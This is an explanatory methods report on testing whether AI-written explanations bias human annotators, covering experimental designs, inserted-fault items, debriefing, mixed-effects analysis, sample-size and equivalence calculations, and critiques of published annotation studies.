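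These effects can't be assumed to be the same size in labelling, because both experiments used conversations and picked questions people were unsure about. Jones and colleagues found that people who were more confident at the start were harder to persuade. A test with only borderline items will therefore overstate the influence on ordinary ones, so it makes sense to sample both clear and contested items and report the results separately.

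Experiments with written explanations from newer models have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted others' incomes or students' grades with help from GPT-4o. Adding neutral explanations made them follow its predictions more often but did not make them more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, even though people saw the correct answer after every decision. The main counterexample is still the law-school questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are now old, so a project should test the model it uses.

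### Making commissioned arguments resemble natural ones

The main weakness of both commissioned wrong explanations and random direction is that a model may explain an assigned answer better or worse than it would explain its own.

A wrong explanation can be worse because the model fails to argue for the side it was assigned. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, when asked to explain why a claim was false, sometimes replied that it was true. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it began by supporting the theory but turned against it while presenting the facts. With that instruction, the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.8. The topic and model were the same, so an analyst could report a large or modest influence depending on one sentence in the prompt.

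The explanations in a test can be more convincing than those from a project's own model because researchers select for persuasiveness. Palta and colleagues had four people compare arguments from four models on 40 question-and-answer pairs, then used GPT-4o because it won most often. That makes sense for finding out whether any model can sway people, but it will exaggerate the influence of a less convincing model. Prompting a model to be persuasive doesn't reliably make its explanations more persuasive. In the income and grades experiment, explanations from a prompt for extreme persuasion contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and people followed them no more often than the neutral ones.

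The simplest precaution is to use the project's normal prompt for both arguments and change only the label to be explained. The model can write several versions for each side, and the leakage test described earlier can confirm which label each version supports. Explanations that fail this test should be rewritten for both sides, because dropping the items where the model couldn't defend a label would leave a test made up of ambiguous items.

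The next step is to choose the pair of explanations that match best, rather than the two most convincing. A well-matched pair has similar word counts, certainty and emotional language, so that "clearly" doesn't appear on one side and "arguably" on the other. Specificity is harder to match, but someone can count the names, numbers, quotations and other checkable details in each text. A statistical test that finds no difference isn't enough to show that the explanations match. Danry and colleagues had only 28 headlines, with one explanation of each kind, so a test could easily have missed moderate differences. It is better to set a limit in advance, such as a 10% difference in length, and rewrite any pair that exceeds it.

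Matching can also remove a clue that annotators would have in real use. If a model's natural explanations for wrong labels tend to be vague, for example, annotators might learn to distrust vagueness. A project can check for this by adding a group that sees the model's natural explanations. If these have an influence of 18 points, say, and commissioned explanations for the same labels on the same items have an influence of 12, the commissioned ones are too weak, and the random-direction result probably understates the influence in practice. The check works only for labels the model would choose itself, so even a small set of its natural errors is worth including.

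### Items with inserted faults

Another way to get a gold label is to change the item. If someone adds an error to a correct piece of code, the project team knows that the new version is faulty and exactly where the error is.

OpenAI used this method to train and test CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that writes critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers, then described each bug as if they had found it during a review. To avoid obvious bugs, the contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.

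These inserted bugs were more serious than natural ones and harder for people to spot. But an earlier rater had already noticed the natural bugs, so they were bound to be relatively easy to spot. A test should include both kinds, because neither represents the natural errors that nobody has noticed.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compares code critiques that contractors wrote alone with critiques they wrote with help from CriticGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Those with help started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They missed fewer serious problems than people working alone but reported more trivial or imaginary ones, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Another trainer preferred the assisted critique over the unassisted one more than 60%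 of the time. The paper also reports that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about imaginary bugs.

A further result shows why known faults are useful. CriticGPT was run on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially because of the problem. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference surely comes from raters correcting real mistakes. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with, and without gold labels nobody can tell how many raters were persuaded by an imaginary fault. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into labels.

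A test for label bias can pair each altered item with its original and show each annotator only one of the two. Some annotators get an explanation describing the fault, and others get one describing the item as sound. This measures false reassurance on the altered items and false alarms on the originals, and the two versions differ little in difficulty. Someone has to check that the originals are sound, and the person who inserted a fault shouldn't label either version. The same method works outside code, for example by changing a figure in a summary. It can also test automated reviewers, such as the code-review system in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

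### Debriefing annotators and isolating the data

Annotators who read wrong explanations may keep believing them or applying rules they learned from them. Danry and colleagues told participants afterwards that some of the AI's feedback had been "simply deceptive", which doesn't tell people which feedback to stop believing. Jones and colleagues gave each participant a list of every question with its correct answer. They had also disclosed in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and warned participants before the conversations that the adviser might be wrong.

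There is good evidence that specific corrections work, at least in the short term. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another AI correct its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below its starting level. A labelling project should also correct each wrong explanation individually, giving the gold label and the flaw in the argument. For items without a gold label, it can explain that the software chose the argument's direction at random. Annotators should get these corrections after their last test item, because earlier feedback would change how much they trust the remaining explanations.

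The labels collected in such a test shouldn't be used for training. Pooling the labels from both directions doesn't fix this, because the influences may not cancel out. In the example above, the pooled share choosing "hateful" would be (58 + 28) ÷ 2 = 43%, not the unassisted 35%. It is safest to run the test on copies of the items, record the condition with every label, and have the export software reject anything marked as test data. If the project needs labels for the original items, it should collect new ones from people who weren't in the test.

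Altered items and commissioned explanations need the same marking. OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on code with inserted bugs, but the descriptions of the bugs stayed attached to the code, and the model was learning to find the bugs. If the same code entered a training set as an example of a good answer, a model trained on it would learn to write the bugs.

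## Sample size and statistical analysis

The test produces a table with one row per label. The columns record the annotator, the item, the condition, whether the model was right about the item, and whether the annotator chose the model's label, m. Subtracting the share of m in the unassisted rows from the share in the assisted rows usually gives a reasonable estimate of the influence. The margin of error is harder to estimate because the usual formula assumes that every row is independent.

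### Labels that share an annotator or an item

An annotator who never counts jokes as hateful will apply that rule to all twenty of their items, so their twenty labels provide less information than one label from each of twenty people. Labels on the same item also resemble each other, because everyone read the same text and, in the assisted condition, the same explanation.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values were higher when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items than when it ignored raters' habits. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. With the higher p-values, some differences that had looked significant no longer would. On one dataset, the number of raters needed for a reliable test rose from 40 to 100.

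The standard remedy is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds(label = m) = b0 + b1·assisted + b2·right + b3·(assisted × right) + annotator + item

Here "assisted" is 1 for rows with an explanation and 0 for the others, and "right" is 1 where the model's label is correct. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It is zero at 50% and negative below that, and using it keeps the predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%.

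The last two terms are random effects. They let the rate of choosing m vary by annotator and by item, and the model treats these differences as draws from a larger population. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, recommend doing this for stimuli as well as participants, so that the conclusions extend beyond the stimuli tested. Beck and colleagues instead analysed one score per person in their greenhouse-gas experiment. That accounts for the similarity between one person's answers, but it treats the seven scored tables as the only ones of interest.

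Explanations also vary in how persuasive they are, so the effect of assistance can differ from item to item. If every item appears in both conditions, the statistical model should include a random slope for items to allow for this variation. Without that slope, the margin of error will usually be too small.

### Reading the coefficients

The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* provides real numbers for this model. About 70 raters per group judged sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group worked unassisted, and another saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts. The published regression predicts accuracy, but its results are easy to restate in terms of m. The analysis grouped all ratings into two labels, so when a rater and the AI were both wrong about a sentence, they had almost always chosen the same label. In the table, b1 comes from the regression, and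 the other values are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value | In percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | How often unassisted raters choose m where the AI is wrong | −0.47 | 38.5% |
| b1 | Influence where the AI is wrong | +0.77 | 38.5% rises to 57.4% |
| b2 | How much more often unassisted raters choose m where the AI is right | +1.38 | 71.3% instead of 38.5% |
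| b3 | How much stronger the influence is where the AI is right | +0.14 | 71.3% rises to 86% |

To convert b1 into percentage points, start from the unassisted log-odds and add the coefficient: −0.468 + 0.768 = 0.300. Then turn the result back into a probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.300) = 57.4%

The assistance therefore moved about 19 raters in every 100 to the wrong label. The coefficient's standard error, which measures how much it would vary between repetitions of the study, is 0.174. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient, corresponds to an influence of between 10 and 27 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the regression had a random effect for raters but none for sentences. But the coefficient is more than four times its standard error, so the finding would probably hold if the regression included both.

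The b3 in the table is small, which means the assistance pulled raters toward wrong verdicts almost as strongly as toward right ones. Where the AI was right, the influence on the log-odds scale was b1 + b3, or about 0.91.

The same coefficient can correspond to very different changes in percentage points, depending on how often unassisted raters choose the wrong label. If only 5% of them had done so, a b1 of 0.77 would have raised the share to about 10%, a change of 5 points instead of 19. A project should report both the coefficient and the change in percentage points. The most reliable way to calculate the change is to use the fitted model to predict the probability of a wrong label for every row twice, once as assisted and once as unassisted, and average the differences.

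### How many labels to collect

The sample size calculation starts with the smallest difference that would matter to the project. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise against simply reusing an effect size from an earlier study. Small studies tend to reach significance and get published when they happen to overestimate the effect.

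Suppose unassisted annotators agree with the model 61% of the time, close to the starting figure in the Delaware news study, and the project wants to detect a rise to 66%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (this chance is called power). The number of independent labels needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

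where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.61 and p₂ = 0.66, this gives 7.85 × 0.4623 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,450.

The labels aren't independent, so the project must multiply that number by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (labels per annotator − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how alike one annotator's labels are, from 0 (no more alike than labels from different people) to 1 (identical). With 20 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the project needs about 2,830 labels per condition, from about 142 annotators. Detecting a rise to 71% takes about 680 labels per condition, from 34 annotators, because doubling the difference cuts the number of labels needed to roughly a quarter.

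Even a small correlation becomes expensive when each person labels a lot. With 200 labels per annotator the design effect is 10.95, and the project needs almost 15,900 labels from 80 people. If it pays per label, recruiting more people for shorter sessions is much cheaper. (Having the same annotators work in both conditions also reduces the requirement, at the risk of carry-over.)

The correlation has to come from a pilot or older data. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations and concluded that they needed at least 2,750 annotators. With ten tables per person, that design effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03.

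To detect a 5-point loss on items where the model is wrong, a project needs the full number of labels on those items alone. Testing whether the influence differs by 5 points between right and wrong explanations takes roughly four times as many labels as testing for a 5-point influence overall, because the test compares two differences, each based on half the data.

### Why more annotators can't replace more items

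If the two conditions use different items, the correlation between labels on the same item adds another term to the design effect. With five labels per item and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect becomes 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.15, and the number of labels required rises from 2,830 to about 4,570.

Using the same items in both conditions removes most of this cost, since an item's difficulty affects both sides equally. What remains is the variation in how persuasive the explanations are. Suppose the influence averages 5 points but varies between items with a standard deviation of 15. With the 2,830 labels calculated above, the standard error of the average influence is roughly

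√(1.8² + 15² ÷ number of items)

in percentage points, where 1.8 is the part that comes from annotators and chance. With 200 items, the power falls from 80% to about 67%. With 50 items, it falls to about 44%. More annotators would shrink only the 1.8, so with fewer than about 70 items, no number of annotators could bring the power back to 80%.

Extra labels on the same item also add less information when the raters' labels are correlated. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which had two people check an AI judge's verdicts on 480 items, allowed for a correlation of 0.5 between the raters. At that level, adding a second rater reduces the variance to 75% of a single rater's, instead of the 50% expected from independent raters, so two raters provide as much information as 1.33 independent ones.

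These formulas are good enough for a budget, but the final plan should use simulation. Most power formulas don't cover studies that sample both people and stimuli (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*). *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) recommends simulating instead. The analyst generates a dataset with a known influence and realistic variation between annotators and items, fits the planned model, and records whether it detects the effect. The analyst repeats this a thousand times, and the share of runs that detect the effect is the estimated power.

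### A non-significant difference is not a clean result

The most common mistake in reading these tests is to treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is no bias (Altman and Bland, 1995, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*). There may be no bias, or the study may have been too small to find it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 69.8% of the time overall, against 67.3% without help. The difference was not significant, even though their accuracy fell by 19 points on the cases the AI got wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence level lowered accuracy on those cases by about 9 points, which the paper counted as over-reliance because the drop was significant (p = .042). It did not count a drop of about 8 points from another form of assistance, which just missed significance.

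Beck and colleagues read their null result for the first three suggestions as evidence against an effect of early errors. With 2,784 participants, they are probably right that any effect was small, but a confidence interval would show how small. Calculating the study's power afterwards wouldn't help, since Naqvi and colleagues note that this adds no information beyond the p-value.

This mistake can determine how a project annotates its data. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 qualities, such as "angry", "funny" and "trustworthy". Two annotators reviewed 40 text fragments with the model's yes-or-no labels in view and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70–80% of the time. In a small blind check, they then labelled without seeing the model's answers.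 Agreement showed "only a slight decrease" and the work took about 50% longer, so Langner and colleagues kept the assisted procedure for another 160 texts.

They don't report the size of the decrease, how many texts the blind round covered, or whether these were the same 40. If it was the same size as the first round, each round had 40 × 24 × 2 = 1,920 judgements. Taking agreement as 75% and pretending that all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference is

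√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,920) = 1.4 points

At best, the check would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3.9 points (2.8 × 1.4), and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Each text produced 48 judgements, so if the rounds used different texts and judgements on the same text had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be 3.35. The shift detectable with an 80% chance would then rise to about 7 points, which is more than 500 of the 7,680 judgements on the later texts.

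Even these figures apply only to the two people who took part. Suppose one annotator's agreement with the model fell by 1 point in the blind round and the other's by 6. The average drop is 3.5 points, but with only two people, the 95% confidence interval for annotators in general runs from −28 to +35. Adding more texts can't fix this. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends recruiting extra groups in small trials for a related reason: the appropriate test, the t-test, gives much wider margins when there are few groups.

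The reported decrease in agreement when the model's labels were removed is also what we would expect if seeing them had raised it. The check was a minor part of a paper about efficient classification, and Langner and colleagues acknowledge that 200 texts may be too few to reveal systematic bias. Still, they use the annotators' agreement with the model as their evidence that its labels match human judgement, and most or all of that agreement apparently comes from people who had already seen the labels.

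### Testing for equivalence

To conclude that an influence is negligible, a project needs a test designed for that purpose. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual one, called two one-sided tests. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest shift that would matter. One test then asks whether the data rule out a shift above the margin, and the other whether they rule out a shift below its negative. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test has its own 5% error rate.)

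Combining this with the ordinary test gives four possible outcomes, shown here with invented results and a margin of 5 points.

| Estimated influence | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No detectable influence, and any influence is too small to matter |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | A real influence, but too small to matter |
| 7 points | 4 to 10 | A real influence that may be large enough to matter |
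| 2 points | −4 to 8 | Undecided |

The last row is the one that people tend to report as "no bias".

If annotators agree with the model 61% of the time and the assistance has no effect, about 1,630 independent labels per condition are needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. The design effect of 1.95 raises this to about 3,180 labels from 159 annotators. A margin of 3 points raises it to more than 8,800 labels. If only shifts toward the model are a concern, it is enough to test the upper limit, which takes about 2,300 labels for a 5-point margin.

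It makes sense to base the margin on how many extra wrong labels a project can tolerate. If the model is wrong on 10% of items and the project can tolerate one extra wrong label per hundred, the margin for the loss on those items is 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a poor rule for label bias, because the projects with the least data would get the widest margins.

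*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether replacing one annotator with GPT-4o mini changes a group's Krippendorff's alpha. Its equivalence margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people, so it reflects ordinary human variation. On political fact-checks, average alpha was 0.098 for the human group and 0.100 with the model, but the equivalence test still failed (p = .155), which can happen when the estimates are noisy.

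The same data show why a margin should be checked against random labels. The margin for the fact-checks was 0.034, but replacing one annotator's labels with random ones lowered alpha by only 0.008, because one annotator among 43 has little effect on it. That margin would accept random labels, so it is too wide to guard against bad ones.

He and colleagues' calculation also treats the number of bootstrap rounds as the sample size, a mistake that is easy to copy by accident. In each round, a computer draws a random sample from the existing items and recalculates alpha. On their other dataset, of film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as the rounds increased from 50 to 500, although nobody had collected new ratings. The safe approach is to take the confidence interval directly from the spread of the bootstrap results, which more rounds make steadier but not narrower. For label bias, each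 round should resample whole annotators and whole items, not individual labels.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An analyst who has seen the data can choose a margin just wide enough to pass, or drop the annotators who disagree most with the model. Preregistration prevents this by putting the plan in a dated public record before data collection starts. For a label-bias test, the plan should specify the main comparison, the regression, the margin, the rules for excluding annotators, and the number of labels at which collection stops. The stopping point matters because checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one raises the false positive rate far above 5%.

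Preregistration also keeps failed predictions on record. Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggested labels would make annotators faster, and they reported that this didn't happen.

Testing many labels also raises the chance of a false alarm. Schroeder and colleagues' New York data, for example, had 20 possible themes. If a project tests 20 independent labels at the 5% level and none is biased, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 labels, each test needs p < .0025 to be significant. Schroeder and colleagues used this correction for four questions about how annotators had experienced the task, with a threshold of about .013.

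Holm's method controls false positives as strictly as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four labels have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.300. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all four, so only the first label counts as biased. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used Holm's method to compare its forms of AI support.

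Either correction makes real bias harder to detect. At the .0025 threshold, each label needs about 90% more data for the same power. It is therefore best to preregister one overall test as the main result and use the corrected tests to identify the affected labels. A label that misses the corrected threshold may still be biased. To claim that all 20 labels are unaffected, the project has to show equivalence for each one. These equivalence tests need no correction, because the claim holds only if every label passes, but each label must have enough data to pass by itself.

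## What a difference, or no difference, shows

Suppose software randomly assigned which annotators saw explanations. If those who saw them chose the model's label more often than the others did, by more than chance can explain, then the explanations influenced them. This is true even if nobody knows the correct labels. To call the influence a bias, a project also needs gold labels or, for questions with several defensible answers, a target population that it named in advance and can defend. Without either, it can report how much the explanations changed people's labels, but not whether the change was good or bad.

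With gold labels, the gain g and the loss h separate several cases. A gain with no loss means the explanations corrected mistakes without causing new ones. If both are large, annotators followed the model whether it was right or wrong. A negative loss, as on the law-school questions described earlier, means annotators became better at catching the model's mistakes. A loss with no gain could mean the explanations persuade only when they are wrong, but often unassisted annotators were already right on nearly all the items the model gets right, so their accuracy there had little room to rise.

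### When nothing seems to change

A test that finds no difference is harder to interpret, because a lack of influence is only one possible cause.

A test can find no difference because gains and losses cancel, as they did in the Delaware news study, or because the test is too small, as the two-person blind check by Langner and colleagues probably was. Only an equivalence test can show that an influence is negligible.

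Annotators may also have ignored the explanations. *Human-AI Complementarity* raised this possibility for its fact-checking experiment, since raters were better than the AI on the sentences in question and might have noticed this. In that case the explanations really had no influence, but the result wouldn't apply to a project whose annotators do read them. Logging how long each explanation stayed on the screen gives some idea of whether annotators read it.

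When a test finds no difference, the cause people most easily miss is that the explanations agreed with what annotators already thought. Suppose the model's label matches the usual unassisted label on 90% of items, and the explanations change the labels of 20 annotators in 100 on the other 10%. Averaged over all items, the effect is only 2 percentage points, which is too small for most tests to detect.

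The remedy is to analyse the items on which unassisted annotators usually reject the model's label, m, separately from the rest. The unassisted group used to pick those items must be different from the one used for comparison, or the influence will look too large. For example, if half of all annotators would choose m on each of a set of items, then on the items where a majority of five happens to reject it, an average of only 31% of those five chose m. A new group would choose it 50% of the time, so it would appear to have moved 19 points toward the model even if it had seen none of the model's output.

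| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| More of the model's labels, no gold labels | The explanations influenced annotators | Whether the new labels are better or worse |
| Clear gain, loss close to zero | The explanations corrected mistakes | Whether the test included enough wrong explanations |
| Clear gain and clear loss | Annotators followed right and wrong explanations; the loss is label bias | Net change at the model's real accuracy |
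| Labels further from a defended target population | Label bias on a question with no single answer | Whether the annotators represent that population |
| Same total accuracy, with g and h unreported | Very little | Whether gains and losses cancelled |
| No clear difference, wide confidence interval | Nothing yet | More annotators and items |
| Influence within the equivalence margin, but explanations rarely opposed annotators | Little influence on this mix of items | Contested items |
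| Influence within the margin, and explanations often opposed annotators | Influence too small to matter for these people and items | Other annotators, tasks and models |
| Higher agreement between annotators, no gold labels | More uniform labels | Whether they are uniformly right |

### Agreement and correctness

Project teams often misread the last of these patterns because they usually treat agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose an item has two possible labels and 70% of unassisted annotators choose the right one. Two of them will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If an explanation persuades 90% of annotators to choose the label it argues for, agreement rises to 82%, whether that label is right or wrong.

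For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of those who managed annotation tried to reach high agreement because outsiders expect it before they accept the labels, though several said that agreement doesn't imply correctness.

One interviewee's team coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and couldn't agree on how many times to count a remark in an interrupted exchange. They agreed more when they coded longer stretches of text, but three references to a woman's wanting sex then counted as one. The interviewee thought that repetition affects listeners, so the more consistent labels missed part of what they were meant to measure.

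Showing everyone the same model output raises agreement more directly. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, only 8% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested were ticked by all five unassisted annotators. When the interface highlighted those themes in advance, the figure was 38%. They point out that shared suggestions inherently raise measured agreement, so a researcher who cites agreement as a sign of quality has to be confident that the model's suggestions are more correct than people's own judgements. Beck and colleagues note that studies that found high quality in labels based on model suggestions have often measured quality by agreement, which may overstate it.

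*JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels made by people and AI together, warns that methods built for independent judgements treat a shared bias as strong evidence. For example, if three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time on two-label items, they are right 98% of the time when all three agree (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³)). If all three repeat an explanation that is right 80% of the time, their unanimous label is right only 80% of the time. In that case, a project that stops collecting labels once the first three match would stop too early.

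Whether an explanation *should* raise agreement depends on why people disagreed. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of annotation problems, and four of them matter here:

- **Error:** An annotator didn't follow the instructions, perhaps from tiredness. An explanation can legitimately correct this.
- **Ambiguity:** The instructions don't settle the case. An explanation supplies a rule, but the project should have chosen that rule itself.
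- **Impossibility:** The item contains too little information, like "He's one of those people" without its thread. More agreement here is a warning sign, because nobody has learned anything that would justify it.
- **Subjectivity:** The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. More agreement may mean that the labels no longer record how people differ.

### The arithmetic behind ReasonScaffold

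The ReasonScaffold experiment of March 2026 produced nearly perfect agreement that is hard to interpret. Four annotators per task labelled 500 conversational utterances for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and for whether each one expressed an opinion. They were not told there would be a second round, in which they saw the model's reasoning, along with examples it had invented for each label. Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion, though annotators revised only 0.74% and 1.05% of their labels.

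Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava interpret this as clarification, not anchoring. They argue that annotators revised few labels and did so in both directions, such as from negative to positive and the reverse, whereas anchoring would typically shift labels in one direction. They add that kappa compares annotators with each other, not with the model. They urge caution about the 0.98 because the dataset was small. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure anchoring directly, that agreement may have risen without labels becoming more correct, and that the reasoning may have given annotators shared biases.

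A low revision rate and revisions in both directions are weak evidence that the explanations didn't bias the labels. The model's reasoning will favour "positive" for some utterances and "negative" for others, so annotators who followed it every time would also revise in both directions. The revision rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the reasoning opposed an annotator's first label. If it opposed 1.5% of first labels, the 0.74% revision rate would mean that annotators gave way about half the time. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava calculated the model's label probabilities and compared them with the human consensus, but they don't report how often the model's label differed from an annotator's.

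The published figures also imply something about the utterances themselves. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula for Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Rewriting it in terms of disagreement gives

observed disagreement = (1 − kappa) × chance disagreement

Chance disagreement, c, is how often two annotators would differ if they handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. For sentiment, observed disagreement fell from 0.24c to 0.02c, a drop of 0.22c. (Revising under 1% of labels barely changes c.)

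The number of revisions limits how large that drop can be. Two annotators give two labels per utterance, and one revision can resolve at most one disagreement between them. Revising 0.74% of labels can therefore resolve disagreements on at most 1.48% of utterances, and averaging over all pairs of four annotators gives the same limit. So

0.22c ≤ 1.48%, which means c ≤ 6.7%

Chance disagreement can be this low only if the vast majority of utterances have the same label. If a share p of utterances has the most common label and the rest all have one other label, then c = 2p(1 − p), which equals 6.7% when p is about 96.5%. If the rest were split between two labels, p would have to be higher.

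| | Sentiment | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels revised | 0.74% | 1.05% |
| Highest possible chance disagreement | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| Lowest possible share of the most common label | 96% | 90% |
| Most utterances a pair could have disputed before the reasoning | 8 of 500 | 24 of 500 |
| The same, after the reasoning | 1 of 500 | 13 of 500 |

The rise from 0.76 to 0.98 therefore comes from about seven utterances per pair of annotators. The paper doesn't report how common each label was. If no sentiment label covered about 96% of the utterances, either a published figure is wrong or the kappas and revision rates were computed from different sets of labels.

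Seven utterances are too few to tell clarification from anchoring, and no group took a second look without the reasoning.

Kappa is often this volatile when one label dominates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two people judged whether each criticism in a set of peer reviews was correct. They agreed on 84.7% of criticisms written by humans, with a kappa of 0.12, and on 87.6% of those written by AI, with a kappa of 0.47. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to a dominant label, was 0.81 for the human criticisms and 0.84 for the AI ones. A project that reports higher agreement should give the share of each label, the raw agreement and a confidence interval alongside kappa.

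### "Prompting in the Dark"

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) found that people converged even when the task was to express their own views. Twenty people wrote instructions to make GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 as they themselves would, on a five-point scale. They read the model's labels and revised their instructions at least four times. Half could also see the model's explanations. At the end, everyone labelled 50 other tweets by hand.

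Average kappa between participants' hand labels was 0.333 among those who had used the explanations and 0.193 among those who had not. He, Naphade and Huang report that participants shown explanations also tended to agree more with the model's labels. They conclude that the explanations drew users toward the model's behaviour, when users were supposed to be shaping the model. This convergence is a bad sign because the target was each person's own judgement, though it might not be one under shared guidelines. The convergence also looks like carry-over, because participants labelled the final tweets by hand.

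The evidence is thin, however. Two participants assigned to see explanations turned them off, one after the first round and one from the start, and the researchers counted both in the group without explanations. This left 8 people with explanations and 12 without. People who turn explanations off may be more independent-minded, so moving them could have created part of the difference.

The figures for agreement with the model are also less clear than the conclusion. By the end of the session, GPT-4o's labels matched participants' hand labels 56% of the time with explanations and 54% without. The labels GPT-4o produced from participants' first instructions matched 59% and 51% of the time. He, Naphade and Huang attribute this early gap to chance, because participants wrote those instructions before seeing any explanations. But participants labeled by hand after seeing the explanations, which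 could have moved their labels toward GPT-4o's first-round labels. Collecting hand labels at the start as well would have shown whether this happened.

### Do unassisted labels deserve to be the standard?

One participant in that experiment said GPT-4o's explanations had given "some insights to modify my rules". If an explanation can teach people to label better, it seems odd to judge their later labels by their earlier ones.

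The case for using unassisted labels as the standard is that they are independent of the model and that different annotators' mistakes partly cancel out. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators made more systematic errors when they started from suggested labels and more random errors when they worked alone. If a project aims to record how a population reads something, unassisted readings are also the data it needs.

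However, people working alone also make shared mistakes. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for attributes of the speaker, and an expert later reviewed items on which the annotators and the model disagreed. When annotators applied a label, they were usually right (precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels), but they often missed about half the cases where a label applied. In one missed case, an Italian speaker complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and the model correctly inferred that the speaker was vegetarian. These figures exaggerate the problem because the expert reviewed mainly disputed items.

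James argues that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned gold standard, and notes that feedback and worked examples make novices more consistent. An explanation that applies the guidelines to a real item could also make them more consistent. Schroeder and colleagues say model suggestions may teach newcomers a complex task, but they didn't test this.

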